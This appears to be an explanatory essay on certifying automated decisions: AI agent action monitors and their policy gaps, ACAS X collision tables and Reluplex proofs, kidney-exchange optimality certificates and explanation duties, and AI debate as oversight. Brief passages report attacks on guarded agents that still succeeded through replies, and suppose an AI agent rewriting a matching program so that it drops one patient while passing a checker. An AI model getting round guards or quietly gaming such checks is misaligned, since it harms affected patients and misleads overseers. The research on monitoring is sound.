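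On 207 tasks, no agent broke a specification, while the best alternative method reached 93% compliance. The design nearly guarantees this, since the monitor blocks any action that would break a specification used for scoring. The agents also completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternatives, which is a more informative result. After the monitor blocked an action, they could return to a verified plan.

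### The limits of the policy

Writing the policy is arguably the hardest part, because a proof covers only what the policy mentions. Sankar and colleagues' guard checks an agent's actions but not what it tells people. Attacks that did harm through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of the guarded customer-service and travel cases, compared with 41.0% without the guard. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that someone writing a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but forget to require matching dates.

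Even Necula and Lee's short policy differs slightly from its description in words, under which filters may read only the packet and a small working area. The formal precondition allows a filter to load any eight bytes whose starting position is a multiple of 8 and lies inside the packet. If the packet has 65 bytes, the filter may start at position 64 and read seven bytes past the end. This is harmless if the operating system leaves that space empty, but the proof doesn't establish that it does.

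A policy that is too strict is easier to notice than one that is too weak. When Sankar and colleagues' policy prevented agents from registering patients, the medical tasks failed. If a policy doesn't cover a danger, everything appears to work until the harm occurs.

People can reuse policies. Necula and Lee used one policy for all four filters, and He and colleagues use the same specifications for every task in a domain. Sankar and colleagues' policies for retail, airline and telecom agents have 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, short enough for people to read closely. Reuse makes a careful review worth the effort, but any mistake the reviewers miss affects everyone who relies on the policy.

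Researchers can also test a specification before they rely on it. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) introduce faults into verified programs. If the verifier still accepts an altered program, the specification may be too weak. They tried this on 794 real Dafny programs, examined some of the undetected changes, and found five weak specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) has a model propose plausible wrong answers and measures what share of them a specification rejects.

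*SWE-Proof* (2026) goes further and has AI agents write incorrect programs that are meant to satisfy the specification. For one problem in the web framework Django, 19 such attempts reached the verifier and none exposed a weakness. One program satisfied the specification, but it also passed the task's hidden tests, so it was a legitimate solution. These methods can reveal a weak specification, but they can't show that it covers every danger, because they also depend on someone's idea of what counts as wrong.

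People ultimately make that judgement by comparing the policy with what they want. He and colleagues go through each policy document clause by clause and check that every enforceable rule about changing data has a formal counterpart. The errors in CLEVER suggest that reading alone is not enough, since people had written and published those specifications. AI agents found the errors while trying to prove things about the specifications. They often supported their objections with counterexamples, which a person can check much more easily than they can notice a missing condition.

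## Aircraft collision avoidance: acting on a computed table

A pilot who receives a collision warning has no time to examine a proof, so someone has to check the advice in advance. On 10 July 2026, an Iberia Airbus and an Air Europa Boeing 787 were flying towards each other at the same altitude near the Canary Islands. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large airliners must carry, sounded warnings in both cockpits. The Airbus descended 500 feet, the Boeing climbed 400 feet, and both flew on safely, as *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026) reports.

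TCAS follows rules that people wrote. It projects both flight paths forward in straight lines, and if the aircraft will soon pass too close, it works out whether climbing or descending would give more separation. Engineers added exceptions and adjusted the settings over many years. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) notes that TCAS contains "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". An engineer can read such a rule but may be unable to find out why it is there.

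The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing a successor, ACAS X, which replaces most of these rules with a table of numbers that a computer fills in.

### How the computer fills in the table

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the method. The designers first define a Markov decision process, which is a model of a situation that changes partly by chance and partly through someone's decisions. Each state of the model gives the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. For each state and each piece of advice, the model gives the probabilities of the states that could follow. The designers also assign a very large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to alerting the pilots, reversing earlier advice or demanding a steeper climb.

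The computer then uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet, much as a chess program works backwards from checkmate. Let $J_k(s)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $s$ with $k$ steps to go. If advice $a$ costs $c(a)$ and leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, then

$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c(a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, J_{k-1}(s') \Big]$$

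Here is an example with invented numbers. Altitude comes in blocks, and the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies level. Being in the intruder's block when the aircraft meet costs 1,000, and each step with advice costs 20. Without advice, the aircraft stays in its block half the time and otherwise moves one block up or down with equal probability. After advice to climb, it rises one block with probability 80%, rises two with probability 10%, and stays where it is with probability 10%. Advice to descend has the mirror-image effect. One step before the meeting, the expected costs are:

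| Position of the aircraft | No advice | Climb | Descend | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the intruder | 500 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| One block above | 250 | 20 | 820 | 20 |
| Two blocks above | 0 | 20 | 120 | 0 |

The program uses the last column to calculate the costs one step earlier. For an aircraft one block above the intruder with two steps to go, giving no advice costs 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 120 = 40. Climbing costs 20 for the advice plus 0.1 × 20 for the chance of staying in the same block, or 22 in total. Descending costs 120. Climbing has the lowest cost, so it is the best advice in this state.

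In 2012, the real model had up to 10 million states, and a desktop computer took about 10 minutes to produce a table of about 300 megabytes from it. In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second and looks up the advice, interpolating between the states in the table.

### Why a single entry has no further reason

If advice cost 100 per step in the example instead of 20, the best choice would be to give no advice, at an expected cost of 100 compared with 110 for climbing. The aircraft would still be in the same positions and equally likely to move up or down. So the full reason the table recommends climbing is that climbing has the lowest expected cost under the example's original probabilities and costs.

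People can explain some patterns that run through many entries. In a simplified version of the table, Kochenderfer and colleagues found a notch where the system delays an alert even though the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The delay gives the aircraft time to drift above or below the intruder, which may make an alert unnecessary or show which direction is better. But this does not explain why the notch ends at one altitude and not 50 feet higher, which depends on the numbers in the calculation.

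A program could confirm that the table is optimal for the model by checking every entry against the entries one step later, as with a chess table that stores depths. But while the rules of chess describe the game completely, the aircraft model relies on its designers' judgments. A table that is optimal for the model could still give bad advice if they misjudged how pilots fly or how much a needless alert matters.

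### Simulation and tuning

The designers therefore tested the table in simulated encounters. They replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts. Near collisions are too rare in such recordings to measure the risk accurately, so the designers also generated encounters from statistical models of air traffic. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe how these models work. The model from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory drew on 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites. Further tests covered particular procedures, such as landings on parallel runways, and unlikely encounters that are especially hard to resolve.

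A team of experts compared the simulation results with those of TCAS, looked at individual encounters and asked for changes. The designers adjusted the logic and ran the simulations again, six times in all. In one encounter, TCAS had told the pilot to descend through the intruder's altitude and then reversed this to a climb. ACAS X only told the pilot not to descend, and the pilot probably hadn't intended to descend.

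After this tuning, ACAS X had 47% less collision risk than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. Near collisions fell to 4.8% of the number expected without any system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS. The number of alerts fell sharply in some common situations but rose in another:

| Simulated encounter | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft intentionally 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
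| Aircraft intentionally 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Parallel approaches or departures | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches because the designers had not included them in the model. Simulating these approaches revealed the omission, which no check of the optimisation would have found.

These figures come from the system's own designers and an early version of the table. The FAA planned a flight test for 2013, with prearranged encounters between test aircraft. It planned to install the new logic in existing TCAS hardware, so that any difference in performance would come from the logic. Once the table is final, authorities can standardise and certify it, and manufacturers can install an update without rewriting the code.

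### A proof of which advice is safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) tested the table without relying on the designers' probabilities or costs. They used equations of motion to work out when a given piece of advice is safe, then compared the result with the table. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

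Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, and the pilot responds at once. The model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, until the aircraft reaches this rate. After about three seconds, the height it has gained by time $t$ is at least

$$25t - \frac{25^2}{2 \times 8.04} \approx 25t - 39 \text{ feet}$$

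The pilot's aircraft has therefore gained 100 feet after at most 5.56 seconds. An intruder flying level at the same starting altitude and approaching at 800 feet a second covers about 4,450 feet in that time. The advice is safe if the aircraft start more than about 4,950 feet apart, because the pilot will be 100 feet higher before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet. A person can follow this argument without knowing how the computer chose the advice.

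Jeannin and colleagues proved general conditions of this kind in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions. Their most natural definition of a safe region refers to every future moment, so it is awkward for a program to test. They therefore derived inequalities that use only the current positions and speeds, and proved the two definitions equivalent. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to generate such inequalities automatically, estimates that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human effort.

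### Where the table and the proof disagreed

The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 states for which the table stores scores. Jeannin and colleagues counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety conditions and some other advice passed. With pilots who respond after three seconds, 2.3% of the states were counterexamples. The other 97.7% include states in which no available advice could be proved safe.

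*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of faulty advice from the table. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet a minute. An intruder 600 feet higher is descending at 1,500 feet a minute, and the two will pass each other in 20 seconds. If neither pilot reacts, the climbing aircraft will pass more than 500 feet above the intruder. But the table's advice is to stop climbing. If the pilot follows it, the aircraft will level off about 70 feet higher, and the intruder, after descending 500 feet, will pass about 30 feet above it. The table's designers had found the same fault in their own simulations and were already correcting it.

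Most counterexamples were less serious. The first analysis assumed that the pilot follows the same advice forever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. When Jeannin and colleagues excluded cases where later advice could still prevent a near collision, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. They turned some of these into test encounters for the designers.

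The comparison took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores, but Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test and not a verification. It assumes that ACAS X has the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft, and it checks only the states stored in the table. Between those states, interpolation can produce advice that is not the best at any of the surrounding states.

### Safe advice and best advice

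The safe region can be used to check whether advice is acceptable, but not whether it is the best available. A system that ordered a climb whenever climbing was safe would pass this check, even if the aircraft were already going to miss each other by thousands of feet. Pilots would soon stop trusting it. To judge whether an alert is worth the disruption, the designers need to know how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, which the proof leaves out by design.

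The best advice under the designers' model can also fail the safety test. ACAS X often waits because an encounter will probably resolve itself, and the designers accept a small risk in exchange for fewer alerts. The safety conditions ignore probability and reject advice if any permitted movement of the aircraft could lead to a near collision. In some cases they are stricter than necessary. When the table and the safe region disagree, someone has to decide whether the table is wrong or the risk is acceptable.

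Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the designers three ways to combine the two approaches. The optimisation could give provably unsafe advice a prohibitive penalty, a monitor could replace such advice in flight, or ACAS X could lower the score of such advice just before choosing. The monitor provides the clearest guarantee, but it adds another component to the system.

### From a table to neural networks

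ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns. Its table took up more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Julian, Lopez and colleagues looked for a smaller representation (*Policy compression for aircraft collision avoidance systems*, 2016). Researchers eventually replaced the table with 45 neural networks that needed less than three megabytes in total.

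The networks only approximate the table, and they produce an output for every possible input, so checking the table does not show that the networks are correct. Testers had run earlier versions of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still fail on an input between the tested ones.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a program that searches for such an input or proves that none exists. Each network had 300 nodes of a type called ReLU, which outputs max(0, *x*). A node is "off" when *x* is negative and "on" when *x* is positive, and a network whose nodes are all fixed as on or off is just a set of linear equations. Consider a tiny network with the output

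$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$$

To prove that *y* is never more than 1, we can check each combination of on and off nodes. If both nodes are off, *y* is 0. If only the first is on, *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If both are on, *y* is 1. The second can't be on while the first is off. With 300 nodes there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex therefore lets the values break the max(0, *x*) rule temporarily and repairs them one node at a time. It splits a node into two cases only after several repairs to that node have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to determine the rest.

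Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Time for completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the cost score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 hours |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
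| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the new advice is the same or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In another test, 35 networks violated the requirement that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored option when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the requirement had been stricter than necessary.

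Even the proofs have limits. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could in principle make it accept a false property. It also produced no certificate that a separate checker could examine, though Katz and colleagues suggested adding one. The proved properties concern only the networks' outputs. Katz and colleagues left a proof that following the advice prevents collisions to future work.

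*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, and cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that it could work on real systems. The ACAS Xu networks were tiny by current standards, with roughly 13,000 adjustable numbers each if their hidden layers are equally wide.

### ACAS X in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have started to accept the computed table for airliners. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets large aeroplanes carry either the current TCAS logic or ACAS Xa, the version for conventional airliners. The rule does not apply to unmanned aircraft. FlightGlobal called it the first major change to the European rules since 2015. In a draft of the regulation, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, described ACAS Xa as the only version of ACAS X with proven equivalence to TCAS in European airspace.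 Regulators therefore judged the table by its performance compared with the existing system and did not require anyone to explain individual entries.

Interest in ACAS X grew in the United States after an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington on 29 January 2025. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because the system withholds such instructions at low altitude. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that ACAS Xa and ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, could have significantly reduced the risk of collision. The NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) also found that the altitude limits on these instructions could be lower for ACAS Xa. Pilots do not receive the table's advice if another rule suppresses it.

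The NTSB wants the FAA to require ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports, but the ACAS Xr standard was still unfinished in early 2026. In November 2026, US lawmakers agreed in principle to require aircraft that broadcast their position to also carry equipment that receives such broadcasts (Noëth, 2026, *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision*). ACAS X can use the received data, but the agreement does not require ACAS X.

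### When pilots depart from the model

All these results assume that aircraft and pilots behave roughly as modelled. An early version of the ACAS X logic assumed that pilots respond to every alert in the same way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warned that safety can suffer when responses vary, and extended the model to include uncertain responses. This makes the advice more robust, but the designers must still estimate how likely each response is.

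Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told one pilot to climb and another to descend. The first pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. The TCAS logic at the time did not detect the need to reverse its advice to the second pilot.

The proof by Jeannin and colleagues also assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line and that neither aircraft turns, so it does not cover much of what can happen in the air. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) partly relaxes these assumptions by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre independently. But it still assumes that pilots follow the advice from ACAS X, and at Überlingen one pilot did not follow the advice from TCAS.

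## Kidney exchange: optimal allocations and the duty to give reasons

Patients in a kidney exchange can have conflicting interests, unlike the crews in a near collision, who want the same outcome. The best plan for the group can leave one patient without a transplant, and that patient may want to know why.

Around 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they want to help. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025) describes how exchange programmes address this. A patient and a willing donor join a pool as a pair, and each donor gives a kidney to a patient in another pair. Two pairs can swap, or three can form a cycle in which A's donor gives to B's patient, B's donor to C's patient and C's donor to A's patient. Many programmes limit the length of these cycles. Hospitals try to do all the operations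 at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney, and a single illness can cancel the whole cycle. A donor with no particular patient in mind can also start a chain of donations.

The UK scheme has about 300 patients registered at any one time and normally looks for matches four times a year, according to Organ Donation Scotland's *The UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme*. A computer chooses the exchanges by solving an integer program, which is like the linear programs in the Kepler proof except that its variables must be whole numbers. Each possible exchange has a variable that is 1 if it goes ahead and 0 if not, and the constraints stop any pair from taking part twice. If a programme allows only two-way swaps, a fast algorithm can find the largest possible number of transplants. If it also allows three-way cycles, the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least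 as hard as every problem in NP.

Whether one patient gets a kidney depends on the whole pool. Suppose pair A can swap with B or with C, and no other exchange is possible, so either B or C has to miss out. If a fourth pair, D, joins and can swap with C, the programme can match A with B and C with D. C's patient now gets a kidney, although nothing about that patient has changed.

### Proving that no plan does better

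Suppose that three pairs, A, B and C, could each swap with either of the others, but the programme allows only two-way swaps. Let $x_{AB}$ be 1 if A and B swap and 0 otherwise, and define $x_{AC}$ and $x_{BC}$ in the same way. The goal is to make $x_{AB} + x_{AC} + x_{BC}$ as large as possible.

Any plan that obeys the rules gives a lower bound on the best total. Swapping A with B gives one swap, so the best total is at least 1. To get an upper bound, the solver drops the requirement that the variables be whole numbers. This relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and its best total can't be lower than the real one, because every real plan is still allowed. Here the relaxed optimum sets all three variables to ½, for a total of 1.5. Nobody can carry out half a swap, but the calculation proves that no plan has more than 1.5 swaps. One more inequality closes the gap:

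| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_{AB} + x_{AC} \le 1$ | Given: A can swap only once |
| 2 | $x_{AB} + x_{BC} \le 1$ | Given: B can swap only once |
| 3 | $x_{AC} + x_{BC} \le 1$ | Given: C can swap only once |
| 4 | $x_{AB} + x_{AC} + x_{BC} \le 1.5$ | Half of line 1, plus half of line 2, plus half of line 3 |
| 5 | $x_{AB} + x_{AC} + x_{BC} \le 1$ | The total is a whole number, so round down |

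The upper bound now equals the lower bound, so one swap is the best possible and one pair must miss out.

This table is essentially a certificate in the VIPR format. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) introduced the format so that people could write their own checkers without knowing how solvers work. Besides combining inequalities and rounding, a VIPR certificate can split a problem into cases. In the example, if A swaps with B, neither of the other swaps is possible, and if they don't swap, line 3 allows at most one swap. The total is at most 1 in both cases, so the certificate can state this bound without either assumption. As with the proof logs of SAT solvers, the checker only has to check the lines in order.

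Integer-programming solvers, like SAT solvers, occasionally return wrong results, so certificates are useful. But Cheung and colleagues warn that short ones may not exist. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports that one mathematical problem, divided into 38 parts, produced 14 gigabytes of VIPR certificates. These took 33 minutes of processor time to check and did not cover the division into parts. An earlier team had estimated that a certificate for a single undivided run would exceed a terabyte.

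Certified solving is also slower. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a widely used solver with an exact mode that can write VIPR certificates. Of 350 test runs that at least one version of the solver finished within two hours, the exact mode finished 161 and the ordinary mode 342. A checker verified in the proof assistant HOL4 can examine the certificates. However, the certificates cover the problem only after the solver has simplified it, so an overseer must trust the simplification or check it another way.

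As with the formula for the Pythagorean triples, a valid certificate can't show that the program misstates the problem. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) notes this limit for VIPR. In kidney exchange, someone might forget to include a pair. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), the UK policy in force since April, the organisation may declare a matching run void and repeat it if its own error excluded a pair, but the result stands if a transplant centre made the error.

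### Three equally good plans

The programme in the example could swap A with B, A with C or B with C. All three plans are optimal, and the same five-line certificate proves it for each. If the programme chooses A and B, the certificate proves to C's patient that somebody had to miss out, but it doesn't explain why it should be this patient, because the proof treats the three pairs alike.

In practice, the choice among optimal plans may depend on software details unrelated to medicine. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) write in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* that which pairs a plan includes is "left up to the whims of solvers". Barkel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Demeulemeester and others, who found that a general-purpose solver did not return all optimal plans with equal probability.

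A certified calculation can even favour some patients over others. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for integer programs that AI agents have rewritten to make them easier to solve. It accepts a rewritten program if every solution of either version can be converted into a solution of the other that is at least as good. The checker accepted correct rewrites of all 240 problems in a standard collection, typically in under a second, and rejected all 12,544 certificates known to be invalid. But suppose an agent rewrote the three-pair program by deleting the swaps A–C and B–C. The best total would still be one swap, so the rewrite would meet the criterion, yet C's patient could never get a kidney. Bai and colleagues deliberately allow rewrites to discard solutions, which is sensible when only the total matters.

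Some patients who miss out can be given a reason specific to them. In an example from Chang and colleagues, pair 1 can swap only with pair 2, but pairs 2, 3 and 4 can form a three-way cycle. The cycle gives three transplants and the swap gives two, so a programme that maximises transplants always leaves out pair 1. The programme can tell pair 1's patient that any plan including them would give the group at least one fewer transplant.

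A programme could look for such a reason by solving the problem again with the patient required to be included. If the best total falls, a second certificate can prove that including this patient lowers it. If the total stays the same, as it does for C's patient, the patient missed out because of a tie.

### How programmes rank plans

Real programmes use several criteria in a fixed order. The solver optimises the first, adds the result as a constraint, optimises the next, and so on. The UK policy and Barkel and colleagues' description of the Spanish programme give these orders:

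| Priority | United Kingdom | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most two-transplant exchanges, including three-transplant exchanges that contain one | Most transplants |
| 2 | Most transplants | Most separate exchanges |
| 3 | Fewest three-transplant exchanges | Most alternative links that could rescue part of an exchange if a transplant falls through |
| 4 | Most two-transplant exchanges contained in larger ones | Best total weight of the chosen transplants |
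| 5 | Highest total match score | |

The order of the criteria can decide who gets a kidney. Suppose pairs 1, 2 and 3 can form a three-way cycle, as can pairs 4, 5 and 6, and the only possible two-way swaps are 1 with 4 and 2 with 5. Spain's criteria select the two cycles, which give all six patients a kidney. The UK's criteria select the two swaps, so the patients in pairs 3 and 6 don't get one. A solver could certify each plan as optimal under that country's criteria.

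The UK has reason to prefer short exchanges, since only about 69% of the transplants it selected between 2019 and 2023 went ahead. But in this example, that preference could lead to fewer transplants. If each transplant is viable with probability *p* and a failed exchange produces no transplants, the cycles give 6*p*³ transplants on average and the swaps give 4*p*², so the cycles give more whenever *p* is above 2/3. No certificate can show which order of criteria a country should choose.

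The UK programme uses its match score as a tie-break. A potential transplant earns 50 points for every earlier matching run its patient has taken part in, up to 50 if the patient's immune system rejects most donors, up to 15 for a good tissue match, and 3 if the two donors' ages are less than 20 years apart. Suppose pair A can swap with pair B or pair C, and B's patient has been through one more run than C's. If everything else is equal, the programme chooses B, and C's patient can understand why. But if the two patients have equal points, C's patient might miss out because B's donor is a better tissue match than C's donor for A's patient, who is a stranger to C's patient.

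If the total scores are also equal, the policy's matching rules give no further tie-break, and the programme could choose by lottery. In the three-pair example, drawing one of the three plans at random would give each patient a two-in-three chance of being matched. *Proof Logging for Projected Enumeration (and Counting?) Problems in VeriPB* (McCreesh, Nordström and colleagues, 2026) describes certificates that prove a list of solutions complete, so a programme could in principle prove that its draw included every tied plan. But the list can be very long. Ten separate groups like the one in the example would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, tied plans.

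Chang and colleagues call an ordinary solver repeatedly to build a lottery over a small number of plans, without listing every plan. Their method can also give up some transplants for fairness. In their four-pair example, choosing the swap and the cycle with equal probability gives pair 1's patient a one-in-two chance, but reduces the average number of transplants from 3 to 2.5. They also prove that any patient who could take part in a two- or three-way exchange can be included by giving up at most three transplants. In simulations of a pool that changes over time, shuffling the pairs before each run reduced waiting times almost as much as the more elaborate lotteries did.

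### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court,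 which then weighs both sides' interests.

An optimality certificate alone would fail this test because it describes every step in detail. It also contains data about everyone else in the pool, so a programme could probably show it only to an auditor. The programme would come much closer to passing if it gave the patient the ordered criteria, their own points and the result of solving the problem again with them included. For instance, it could tell C's patient that one more matching run would have put them ahead. The explanation must also describe the procedure actually used. If the order of the pairs in a file decided a tie, a programme that disclosed only its official criteria would arguably have left out the step that determined the outcome.

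It is unclear how far the ruling applies to kidney exchange. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone, but laboratories and clinicians review the transplants a solver selects. That review does little for a patient the solver left out. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and a patient could make a similar argument about a matching run. The ruling does not bind British courts, although the UK has kept its own version of the GDPR.

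The EU AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, interpreting their output and overriding it. Article 86 lets a person affected by certain decisions ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

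These duties have different start dates. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027.

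Kidney exchange may also fall outside both articles. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, but it does not mention organ matching. A conventional integer-programming solver might not count as an AI system under the Act.

If Article 14 applied, a certificate would help the people in charge by ruling out solver errors. They would still need to know what happens if they override the plan, since adding one patient can remove several others. Under Article 86, the criteria and their effect on the patient would probably count as main elements of the decision, while the certificate would be supporting evidence.

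### Can a proof replace reasons?

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) argues that explanation is only one way to hold a system accountable. Statistics can show that it performs well overall, and a theoretical guarantee can show that it follows the agreed rules. People accept a lottery as fair because of its procedure, even though nobody can fully explain why a particular number came up. The paper also warns that a duty to explain can make a system, or the person using it, reject the best solution in favour of one that is easier to defend, which in kidney exchange could mean fewer transplants.

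Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that guarantees work best when people can state both the problem and the solution formally. People can do this for a matching run once the criteria are fixed, but not for the choice of criteria. For problems whose goals are unclear or whose inputs may be wrong, they recommend explanation. They also think that, for now, AI systems should have to give explanations wherever the law would require them from a person.

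In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) discuss a patient, Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. They think Tom is owed a justification, meaning morally good reasons for the result, rather than an account of how the algorithm works. Automatically generated explanations are a poor substitute, partly because they may not reflect how the system reached its decision. Understanding an algorithm can also reduce trust in it, as in their example of a simple and otherwise fair allocation rule that lowers the chances of patients who drive a red sports car. A solver that favours the pairs listed first has a similar flaw, which a proof of optimality would not reveal.

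Babic and colleagues think it is ordinarily wrong to allocate organs at random. This objection is much weaker for tied plans, because the lottery starts only after the programme has applied every criterion it considers relevant. The programme can then give C's patient a complete justification: there were not enough possible swaps for everyone, the criteria ranked the plans equally, and each patient had the same chance. A proof supports the claim about the number of swaps, but people have to defend the criteria and the lottery.

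Reasons also help patients find mistakes that a proof can't detect. Before each UK matching run, staff confirm which tissue types each patient can't accept. If one of these entries is wrong, the solver may exclude a suitable donor, and its certificate will still pass every check. A patient who learns that this entry ruled out a donor can ask for another test. *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, a public record from NHS Blood and Transplant that mainly concerns organs from deceased donors, says that individuals can challenge the information the organisation used and that it will explain why it accepted or rejected the challenge.

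## AI debate and interactive proofs: checking a search too large to read

A patient who disputes one entry in a matching run can expose an error without following the whole calculation. Debate, a proposal for overseeing AI systems, gives an opponent a reason to look for such errors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a game in which two equally capable AI systems answer a question, such as which of many possible actions is best, and take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system only for winning.

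### One line through the tree

A novice at the board game Go can't judge a move that a strong program recommends. But a second copy of the program can answer with the best countermove it finds, the first copy can reply, and so on until the game ends. The novice then only has to count the score.

The full reason a chess move wins is the whole tree of possible games, and the judge sees only one of them. That game is informative because both sides play to win. In the chess position where White must play the king to g2, one debater, Alice, claims that this move wins and plays White, while her opponent, Bob, denies it and plays Black. If the move wins, Alice has a winning answer to everything Bob tries, and otherwise Bob has a defence against everything she tries. With perfect play, Alice therefore mates Bob exactly when she is right. If she also claims that no other move wins, Bob can dispute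 this by picking another first move and playing White himself. However, if Bob plays badly, Alice can win with a false claim.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast program $H$ to work out which questions debate can settle. If $q$ is the question and the debaters make the statements $x_1, x_2, \dots$ in turn, Alice can force a win when

$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \dots\; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots) = 1$$

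Alice needs a good statement (∃) for every reply Bob could make (∀), as in a forced win in chess. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, questions of this form cover all of PSPACE, the problems solvable with memory that grows in the same way. A judge who reads a single argument with no opponent can settle only problems in NP. Debate probably can't settle chess on large boards, which is EXPTIME-complete, unless a rule limits the length of the game.

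Debate can also settle a count. Suppose Alice says that there are five primes from 1 to 8, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses the half to dispute:

| Range | Alice's count | True count | Does Bob dispute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 5 to 8 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
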